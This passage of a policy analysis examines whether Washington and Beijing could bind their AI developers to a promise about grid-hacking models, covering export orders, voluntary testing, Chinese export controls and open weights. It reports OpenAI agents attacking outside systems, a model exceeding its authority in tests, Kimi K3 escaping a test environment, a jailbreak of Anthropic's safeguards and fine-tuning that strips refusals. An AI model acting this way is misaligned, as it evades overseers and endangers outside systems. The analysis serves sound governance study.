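The elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for such bills. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But if Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join all the Democrats. Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte had not accepted her changes by the end of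 November. On 2 December, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described an "absence of comprehensive federal legislation".

Congress and the administration were moving faster on chips. On 16 November, Commerce issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad, and members of both parties wanted to add more chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. These measures restrict what China can obtain but do not govern what American companies may release.

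### How the government finds out what a company has built

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI safety institute, is the federal body with the skill to find out which models have a dangerous capability. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let CAISI test their models before release, and that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had done the same by June 2026. The article does not name Meta among them. The agreements are voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could stop sending models.

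Trump's order of 2 June built on this arrangement. It asks companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency sets a classified threshold for which models qualify, and the testing agencies help choose which partners receive a model early. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and Tom's Hardware mentions reports that a still earlier one would have made the review mandatory. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* recounts that industry figures lobbied against the 90-day version. David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI czar but still advised him, called the change to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying a launch. He also expected the review to cover only models that marked a large jump in hacking ability.

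The Fable case shows that voluntary testing can miss ways around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said it had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards with the US government, the British institute and others before release, according to *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026). Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around them. Anthropic later said the government issued its order after learning of Amazon's report. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, disputed the suggestion that a telephone call had prompted the order. S&P Global quotes him as saying that the government "makes its own independent assessments", and he named CAISI as the body that makes them.

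The two sides also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks described it as making a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic said it exposed minor flaws that other public models could find too. A promise to Xi about "dangerous capability" would need someone with the authority to settle such a dispute. In June nobody had that authority, so the government imposed its own view by letter.

Some states require more than Washington does. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a summary of their risk assessments for each new frontier model, and to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires incident reports, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits by outside firms. These laws would help a federal official who wanted to keep the promise,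 but perhaps too late, because a summary published on the day a model is released leaves no time to prevent the release. In addition, the reports go to state officials, who have no duty towards Beijing and no part in its talks with Washington.

The White House has tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In February 2026, his staff wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that they were "categorically opposed" to a state bill on safety plans and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill, by a Republican, cleared a state House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate.

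The FTC can compel companies to answer questions and, unlike CAISI, can demand documents under legal penalty. In September an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating the industry, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). But the FTC's lawyers mostly look into what a company has already done, and they do not test unreleased models.

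### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

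Each company committed to four layers of control. It monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor then checks the monitoring too, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe a method of testing.

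Even if every company honoured the accord, that would not fulfil the promise to Xi. According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories undertake, among other things, to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That wording covers models that misbehave, but not a model that breaks into a power grid because a customer asked it to. A company could hire its auditor, brief its board committee and sell such a model without breaching the accord.

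The accord also has no legal force, so nobody can sue a signatory for breaching it, although Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The FTC might argue that a company deceived its customers if it advertised these controls and did not have them. This is probably the closest the accord comes to carrying a penalty, which would be for the false claim rather than for releasing a dangerous model. The signatories agreed that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

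Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton is a corporate lawyer who led the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. The members include Vance, Bessent, the chairman of the FTC and the Pentagon's chief technology officer (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026), the group has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's role.

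Bessent's membership could matter for the promise because he also runs the dialogue with He Lifeng. If Beijing asks for a limit on American companies, he can take the request to the Force, whose members include the head of a regulator. But the announcement gave the Force no power to issue rules or fines. Its charter calls for dealing with threats without overregulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

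The export letter was a much stronger sanction than anything in the accord. Wilful violations of export law can bring prison sentences, and losing a flagship product worldwide costs more than any fine in the state laws. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. Before the letter, the company had reportedly refused an official request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes how, after the letter, Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities review its frontier models before release, and the controls were lifted. Mayer Brown adds that on 26 June another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request.

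Those concessions show that companies respond to a threat they believe. The threat is also unpredictable. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty* notes that the letter lifting the controls set no criteria for bringing them back, offered no hearing or appeal, and created no standard for other companies. A developer trying to comply in advance would have to guess what the government wanted.

### Why a company's own restraint is no substitute

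During 2026 the companies stopped themselves more often than the government stopped them. After its AI agents attacked outside systems during the summer (described in a later section), OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August and paused training again in September after further incidents. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

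These decisions were a real disadvantage in a race for customers, and they are good evidence that at least one company takes some dangers seriously. They are not evidence that Washington controls the company, because there is no sign that an agency ordered them. Chinese officials would find it hard to tell a company's own decision from a government order. If Trump had made his promise in September, they would have watched a risky American model fail to appear in October and might have concluded that he was keeping his word. If OpenAI then fixed the problem to its own satisfaction and released the model in March, the same officials would think that he had broken it, though he would have done nothing in either month.

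A foreign government also can't hold the company to its voluntary pause. OpenAI chose the standard its model had to meet and can change it, and its pause did not bind Meta or xAI. The public learned of the shelved release from a newspaper report. A company that holds back once may not do so again. In April, Anthropic limited access to an early version of Mythos because of its hacking ability. Two months later, by the government's account, it refused to withdraw a model with the same underlying capabilities. Anthropic thought the danger was slight and may have been right, but a promise between governments can't depend on whether the company agrees that its product is dangerous.

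### The administration's case against rules

Officials' argument for leaving the companies alone is that the United States needs to keep its lead in AI. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He thinks losing the lead would increase the risks from America's adversaries, and that the leading country is better placed to deal with them. Trump postponed the first version of his June order for a similar reason. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, and he did not want to do anything that would get in the way of that lead.

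The events of April give this some support. Anthropic had a model that could find thousands of unknown software flaws, and it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems before others had the same tool. If a hostile government had developed such a model first, defenders would not have had that time. A mandatory delay could shorten the American lead that made these early repairs possible. The Decoder describes Chinese open models as trailing "but not by much", so a 90-day review might use up a good part of that lead.

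Clayton also argues that the Justice Department and product-liability and consumer-protection laws can already deal with harm from AI. He compares AI to aviation, which the United States promoted while also promoting air safety. That comparison somewhat weakens his case, since an American airliner needs a federal certificate before it carries passengers. And the head start in April existed because a company held back a release, and a rule would require the same of companies less willing to do so.

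Some companies asked for rules. In June, OpenAI called for mandatory testing by CAISI before the most powerful models are released, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that government should be able to block a model that poses unacceptable risks. The Decoder suspects that business interest partly motivated OpenAI's position, because large companies can afford tests that would burden smaller rivals.

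The administration's argument is strongest when the rule binds only Americans. In the scenario, Xi has made the same promise, so if he can make Chinese developers comply, an American rule would reduce the US lead much less. American officials who doubt that he can have a reason not to bind their own companies, and Chinese officials can reason the same way about the United States.

### Unable or unwilling?

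The evidence from 2026 suggests that the US government is mainly unwilling, rather than unable, to bind its AI companies. Trump cut the review period, ruled out licensing and directed his lawyers to act against the states, all at times when he could have done the opposite. But in June his officials used a novel reading of a 2018 law to remove two Anthropic products from the world market in one evening. They reportedly had no plans to do the same to other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, treated the order as a vindication of his earlier quarrel with Anthropic. The speed of this action against a company the government dislikes shows that it has more power over the others than it chooses to use.

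A president more willing to bind AI companies would still lack much of the legal power to do so. He could not lawfully stop a company from selling a dangerous model to Americans, might lose in court if he restricted foreigners' access, and could test models only with the companies' consent. A supportive Congress could fix most of this, though not quickly.

The June order has also made it harder for the US government to claim that it can't stop a company from selling a model. If a Californian company one day sells the model that Trump promised to keep off the market, an American diplomat may accurately explain that no statute allowed the government to prevent the sale. Chinese officials will then ask why the government didn't send a letter, as it did with Fable 5.

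The ratings below apply to the promise to Xi, with federal law as it stood in early December 2026.

| Requirement | Rating | What the government has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal authority** | Partial | Export letters that can restrict foreigners' access, on a contested reading of the law | Any statute that lets an agency block training, or release to Americans |
| **Information** | Partial | Voluntary disclosure to CAISI, FTC demands for documents, reports that some states require | A federal duty to report a dangerous capability before release |
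| **Inspection** | Absent | Skilled testers at CAISI, who work with the companies' consent | The right to test a model when its developer refuses |
| **Sanction** | Partial | The threat of an export order, which moved Anthropic within hours; the accord adds nothing enforceable | A predictable penalty that applies to every developer and to domestic sales |

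## What the Chinese government can make its AI companies do

Under such an agreement, Xi would promise Trump that no Chinese company will release an AI model able to break into power grids. Many people assume that he could keep this promise with a single order, since China's ruling party answers to no court or opposition and the country's biggest technology companies know that the party punishes firms that defy it. If they are right, only the United States would be unable to bind its AI developers.

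Chinese officials have more power over their large AI companies than American officials have over theirs. But so far they have used it mainly to police the political content of chatbots' answers and to keep valuable technology under Chinese control. They also encourage the open releases that would make Xi's promise hard to keep.

### Rules for AI services inside China

Since August 2023, any company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public has had to follow interim measures that the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued with six other bodies. If the service could influence public opinion, which covers almost any general chatbot, the company must carry out a security assessment and register, and in practice it does both before launch. The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

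A Chinese company must register a chatbot before launching it in China, whatever the model can do. American federal law has no equivalent requirement. China's Cybersecurity Law also forbids supplying programs made specifically for breaking into networks, and doing so can be a crime. A general-purpose model that happens to be good at hacking is probably not such a program.

However, the 2023 measures protect the public in China, so they don't apply to a service that a Chinese company offers only abroad. They also cover services that a company runs, so it is unclear how far they reach a company that only posts a model's weights for download. These are the cases Trump would worry about. To keep his promise, Xi would need some control over the AI services and models that leave the country.

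### The export controls proposed in October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026) lists 23 of them under AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The Chinese law firm JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six prohibited AI technologies and 17 restricted ones.

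One of the six comes close to the subject of Xi's promise. It is AI that generates malicious code and adapts it to avoid detection, if it performs above set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute writes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the thresholds concern success at tasks such as escaping from a sealed test environment and self-replication. The ministry probably had China's own infrastructure in mind, since Chinese law uses "critical information infrastructure" for facilities in China, but a tool that can break into a Chinese power grid could probably break into an American one.

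The draft also restricts the weights, source code and architecture of leading models. A model is covered if it meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights;
- it ranks among the world's top ten.

ChinaTalk's analysis of the draft, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), shows how these tests would differ in practice. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10²⁶ operations, and the largest had used about a fifth of that. Four Chinese models released since mid-2024 have more than two trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The top-ten test is the vaguest, because a model could qualify through its performance, the number of requests it handles worldwide, its safety or its training efficiency,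 and the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count.

The ministry promised that most AI technologies would remain freely exportable. Chinese companies could sell foreigners access to a restricted model through a website, an app or an API without a licence, because the model itself would stay in China. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that installing the same model on infrastructure abroad would count as an export. Officials could still order a company to cut off its foreign customers.

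The draft's treatment of open release is a bigger gap. It exempts any technology already in the public domain, for example through open-source release. A company that wanted to release a restricted model openly would get an "automatic licence", and the ministry's spokesperson suggested it could go ahead more or less as soon as it had reported the release. Officials would have a record of the release but might not have time to consider it first. Automatic licences are available only for restricted technologies, so the ban on AI attack tools would still stand. If the ministries applied that ban to general-purpose models, it would be the closest thing in either country to the rule needed to keep Xi's promise.

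None of these prohibitions or licences was in force in early December. The consultation closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the amendment as proposed. The last revision of the catalogue took about six months, from the draft of 2 January 2025 described in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* to the final text reported that July in CGTN's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025). At the same pace, the AI controls would be final around the end of April 2027. But the ministry can give much shorter notice. On 30 November it announced controls on certain legged robots that take effect on 29 December, according to Global Times' *China to impose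 export controls on certain legged robots* (2026).

### What officials learn and what they test

One part of the October package took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register with MOFCOM before exporting any of the 40 technologies. This applies if it sells the technology abroad, licenses it to foreign users or passes into foreign ownership, and the ministry can add other cases. The company must name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that included such a system, and thinks Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license.

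The register shows officials who is receiving Chinese technology, but it doesn't require a company to report that its new model is good at hacking. Companies also decide whether their own exports fall under the rule, according to the ministry's answers in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The form has a question about exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk thinks this may refer to open releases, but nobody outside the ministry seems certain.

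Under the 2023 measures, Chinese regulators can require a company under inspection to explain the source and scale of its training data and how its algorithms work, and to give inspectors technical help. American regulators have no such right. Chinese officials could use this power to examine a model for almost anything, but they have chosen to concentrate on content. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, found that information control was a central goal of China's rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI.

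In 2024 a committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards published the standard test for chatbots, which has since become a national standard. The company assembles at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and breaches of privacy. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse. A model might pass both tests even if it could write working attacks on a power station's control software.

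This standard is formally voluntary, but a company that ignored it probably couldn't register. A mandatory standard on labeling AI-generated content has been in force since September 2025. The committee has also published a framework on AI risks, which discusses loss of control over AI systems and the use of AI to help with biological and nuclear weapons, but it is not binding. In early November 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for developers. These may fill the gap if they cover such risks and are mandatory.

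The companies' own promises are also modest. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments organised by an industry alliance to keep safety teams and test their models for dangers. The commitments don't set a level of risk at which a company has to stop. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations around a major AI conference in Shanghai, found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority. Several people there blamed American chip restrictions, which they said left laboratories with less computing power for testing. If they are right, the restrictions have made it a little harder for Xi to keep the promise Washington would want from him.

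Foreign governments have tested Chinese models for dangerous abilities and published the results. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Kimi K3 broke out of its test environment but did not then attack anyone. The researchers concluded that the model lacked cybersecurity controls. The institute could run the test without Beijing's help because anyone can download Kimi K3's weights, which means that attackers could already download them too. Chinese officials may have run similar tests without publishing them, but it would be awkward for Xi to learn from the British that a Chinese company had broken his promise.

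### Control at work

Beijing's strongest power over companies is its ability to hurt them quickly. In July 2021, a few days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, the CAC ordered app stores to remove its app. A year later, it fined Didi about $1.2 billion. AI companies had a more recent warning in April 2026, when the NDRC ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI start-up that had moved to Singapore.

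Officials can therefore get companies to listen without issuing a formal order. In June and early July, the commerce ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) about limiting foreigners' access to the most advanced Chinese models. According to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), the talks covered both open and closed models, including some not yet released. One source said officials also discussed making any leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law. Capacity's *China reportedly weighs up AI and chip export controls* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the ministry had talked to Alibaba and ByteDance about whether foreigners should be able to download model weights.

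Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that by November Alibaba had launched its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, so nobody could download the full version. Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. No American agency has persuaded several companies to weaken or withhold their products in this way without a formal order, although Anthropic and one other developer limited their releases after government pressure in June.

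These changes call for the same caution as OpenAI's pauses, because they may have other explanations even though they look like obedience to the October draft and Ding and Anderson present them that way. Alibaba had already withheld the weights of its largest models, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, in 2025, and a company with a cloud business has good commercial reasons to do so. Z.ai reviewed the security of its GLM-5.3 model and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before releasing the weights in August, two months before the draft appeared. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, may sincerely believe his public statement that models would soon reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". According to the security firm CrowdStrike, hackers had also just used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, which gave every Chinese developer a reason to worry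 about its reputation abroad.

The most plausible account is that the companies acted for mixed reasons, and that officials made caution less of a competitive disadvantage by showing that rivals would face the same pressure. This is still a form of control that Xi could use to keep his promise, but it wouldn't produce a perfectly safe model. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety firm Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing offensive material from a model's training strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but can't eliminate the risk.

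### Where control weakens

The first weakness is that no single body decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. The CAC judges chatbots' content, MOFCOM judges exports, and the NDRC reviews foreign takeovers and now promotes safety standards. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the industry's growth. Each can act against a company within its own field, but a model might satisfy all of them and still be dangerous, because none is responsible for asking whether it could shut down a port. Outsiders seldom see quarrels between ministries, so it is hard to say how much rivalry slows decisions. The top leadership can settle a dispute when it pays attention, as it presumably would if the dispute involved a promise to an American president. A request from Washington would also easily reach the officials who drafted the ban on exporting attack tools, because they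 are MOFCOM colleagues of He Lifeng, Bessent's counterpart in the dialogue.

Provincial and city governments have other interests, because they compete to attract AI companies and several have invested in them. In March 2025, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu all bought into Zhipu. The German think tank MERICS describes a provincially owned laboratory that leads work on a national computing network with Huawei. Under long-standing rules, companies apply to their province's commerce department for technology export licences. Alibaba and DeepSeek are both based in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang. Unless Beijing reserves these decisions for itself, Zhejiang officials would be the first to judge whether the two companies' models may be exported, even though their province profits from the companies' success.

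Large companies also influence the rules that bind them. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, said in The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* that some influential Chinese technology companies had successfully lobbied to change draft policies. This happened with the 2023 measures, whose final text was noticeably less strict than the draft. MOFCOM says it listened to the main companies before it published the October proposal, and the consultation gave them another chance to object.

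A meeting with three companies also leaves out other developers. The phone maker Xiaomi and the food delivery company Meituan have both built models with about a trillion parameters or more. There are also many smaller developers, some of whom start from a larger company's open model and train it further. Stanford HAI, a Stanford research institute, notes that there is no central source of complete information on where open models spread. The authorities know Alibaba's managers, but they may not hear of a small team until its model appears on a download site. The promise to Trump would cover that team as well.

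Beijing has enough control over its biggest AI firms that, if only they mattered, China would sit well towards the grid's "controls its developers" row. Whether it would use that control is a separate question, and its policy on open models matters most to the answer.

### Will Beijing restrict open models?

China's leaders have good reasons to like open models. Releases by DeepSeek and Alibaba put Chinese technology into businesses around the world, attracted talent and investment to Chinese start-ups, and undercut American companies that charge high prices for closed models. Chinese companies are short of advanced chips, so they also benefit when users run the models on their own computers. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi called for China to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing."

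Some observers took this to mean that Beijing had chosen openness whatever the risks. Graham Webster disagrees in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). In the same speech, Xi asked for security and controllability, and for better measures against loss of control. Webster argues that the government wants both openness and security and has not decided how to balance them. He has no doubt that it could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means", and he infers from the continuing releases that officials have not yet found the risk unacceptable.

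Webster doesn't expect fear of dissidents to turn Chinese officials against open model releases. The state already monitors the platforms a dissident would need to reach people, the released models have some political censorship trained into them, and running the strongest ones can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is much more likely to do so. American and British testers had found that recent Chinese models still lagged significantly in offensive hacking, which would help explain why the releases continued.

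Mark Witzke, a scholar at the University of California San Diego, predicts in Shen (2026) that as open models become nearly as dangerous as Anthropic's Mythos, China "may make the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to release. Chinese legal experts have outlined how such restrictions might work. At a meeting in May, they proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and either a ban on public release or a restriction to domestic use for the most sensitive models. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of the meeting.

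Both men gave their views before the October draft appeared. The draft supports Webster's view that Beijing wants both openness and control, since it restricts the strongest models but offers automatic licences to companies that release them openly. Colville thinks the immediate aim is to monitor releases rather than obstruct them. He points out that nobody has yet set up a procedure for automatic licences in technology exports. For imported goods, they usually take about ten working days. But he also thinks the ministries have gained a way to delay or block China's best open releases later. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke comes to much the same conclusion in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, writing that Beijing is not stopping the outflow of open models but has made clear that it can.

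If this is right, Beijing's reason for using the controls matters a great deal to Trump. ChinaTalk classes the controls on frontier models as mainly a protection of intellectual property. Its second article, *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026), treats the wider October package as a search for new leverage over other countries. Beijing uses such leverage by tightening controls in a dispute and relaxing them in a settlement. In November 2025, it suspended a set of rare-earth controls for a year after a deal with Trump. If a control on AI models served the same purpose, Beijing might lift it during a trade deal, at the request of American companies that rely on Chinese models, just when it was protecting American power grids.

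The prohibition on attack tools is probably more likely to last, because it also protects China. Officials were reportedly very worried that Mythos could find flaws in Chinese systems, and a Chinese open model of similar ability would be available to criminals in China as well as abroad. American negotiators would do better to ask for a narrow promise about power grids, which Beijing has its own security reasons to keep, than for a broader one about powerful models in general, which it has a commercial reason to avoid.

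Even so, Beijing could not fully keep such a promise, because it has firm control over large companies but loses control of a model once the weights are public. If a big company broke the promise, the cause would more likely be Beijing's unwillingness than its inability to enforce it, as it would in the American case. If a small developer or an anonymous user broke it, Xi could truthfully say he had been unable to stop them, but Washington would find this hard to believe after seeing Alibaba and Tencent comply.

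The table uses the same scale to rate China's control, both for Xi's promise and for the rules in force in early December 2026. Unlike Washington, Beijing has a right to inspect and a sanction it can rely on.

| Requirement | Rating | What the government has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal authority** | Partial | Registration of public AI services in China; a draft ban on exporting AI attack tools | A final version of the export controls; a rule against releasing a model because of its dangerous abilities |
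| **Information** | Partial | Companies' registration files; reports of technology exports since October | A duty to report dangerous abilities; a view of smaller developers |
| **Inspection** | Partial | A right to question companies about their data and algorithms and to demand technical help; regular tests of content | Known, routine tests for hacking and other catastrophic risks |
| **Sanction** | Present | Power to suspend services, impose heavy fines and undo deals, which large companies take seriously even before a formal order | A way to punish developers and users it cannot identify |

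## Why released model weights escape both governments

Washington and Beijing lose control of an open-weight model in stages, sometimes at different points. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in August 2026, went through every stage.

### Training and the decision to release

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks in a data centre. Beijing can find and enter one in China. If the developer rents chips abroad, the host country's government has authority over the data centre, and Washington has some influence through its chip export rules. Z.ai has reportedly delayed new models because American rules cut its access to rented chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. So governments can slow training from outside, but officials watching a training run can't yet know what the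 finished model will be able to do.

A company can discover a model's dangerous capabilities by testing it before release. On 14 August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai worked with vetted security partners during the delay. It then published all 320 billion parameters under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

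Nobody has full control of a model after its weights are released. Before the release, Z.ai could have retrained the model, offered it only through its own website or deleted it, and Beijing could have ordered any of these. There is no public sign that Beijing did. Under the export rules that China proposed two months later, officials would learn of such a release but might not have time to stop it.

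American law is weaker here. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the voluntary federal review of new models does not cover open-source ones so far. Export rules also exclude information that is already public, so a letter like the one Anthropic received in June would not restrict weights that anyone can download. No one has tested whether the Commerce Department could use such a letter to stop publication. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips and the companies that rent them out are the obvious candidates, and a later section considers controls on them as treaty terms.

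### Copying

Developers usually post weights on Hugging Face, an American site, and often on ModelScope, a Chinese one run by Alibaba. Washington could order Hugging Face to delete a model's page, and Beijing could give ModelScope the same order. Neither order would remove the copies that universities, companies and hobbyists had already downloaded, or stop a cloud company in a third country that had started selling access to the model.

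In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers only, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept circulating. Meta was willing to recall the model and could use copyright law to support its requests. A government that acted later and had to work through foreign courts would have less success removing the copies.

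In September 2025, Alibaba said users had downloaded its Qwen models more than 600 million times. This overstates the number of people involved, since one company's servers may download the same file hundreds of times. Officials cannot determine who has a copy from this figure or any other source.

### Alteration

Alibaba counted more than 170,000 models that other people had made from Qwen. Stanford HAI found that 63 per cent of the new derivative models posted on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese models.

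Some of these derivatives are national projects. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is a version of Qwen, and so is a model that the Japanese laboratory Abeja built with government money, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026, also had public funding, and people who inspected its configuration files found that it was based on DeepSeek V3. If Xi ordered Alibaba to withdraw Qwen, Sea-Lion would keep running under Singaporean law. The Rakuten case also suggests that a recall would miss some derivatives, because their makers don't always say which model they started from.

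Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but researchers have found that this training mostly doesn't survive later changes to the model. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that a very small amount of further training undid it, and that even harmless further training weakened it. Some later researchers designed safeguards to resist tampering. Another group led by Qi tested two of these safeguards in 2024 and found that small changes to the test could make them fail, so their inventors had probably overestimated them.

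Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to last longer. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts on dangerous biology before training began. The model resisted long attempts to teach it the missing knowledge and was no worse at unrelated tasks, but it could still use dangerous information that a user included in a prompt. Xiaojian Li recommended roughly this approach for hacking, where it is probably harder. A developer can drop papers on enhancing viruses and still have a good model for most customers, but finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether one means to fix it or exploit it.

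Safeguards on the leading open models are often weak even before anyone alters them. The Chinese models that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested in 2026 seldom refused hacking tasks. The Decoder reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped with attacks "without pushback" when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested it.

### Private use

Once a user runs the model on a private machine, the remaining control is the criminal law of the user's own country, which usually applies after the harm is done. The cost of hardware is a partial barrier, since the largest models need far more than a home computer, but it is temporary for any given level of ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

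OpenAI traced some ChatGPT requests to hacking groups known as Vixen Panda and Keyhole Panda, including questions about setting up models such as DeepSeek locally. OpenAI could read those questions because ChatGPT is closed. If the users got DeepSeek running locally, nobody outside the group could read what they asked it.

### The attacks of October 2026

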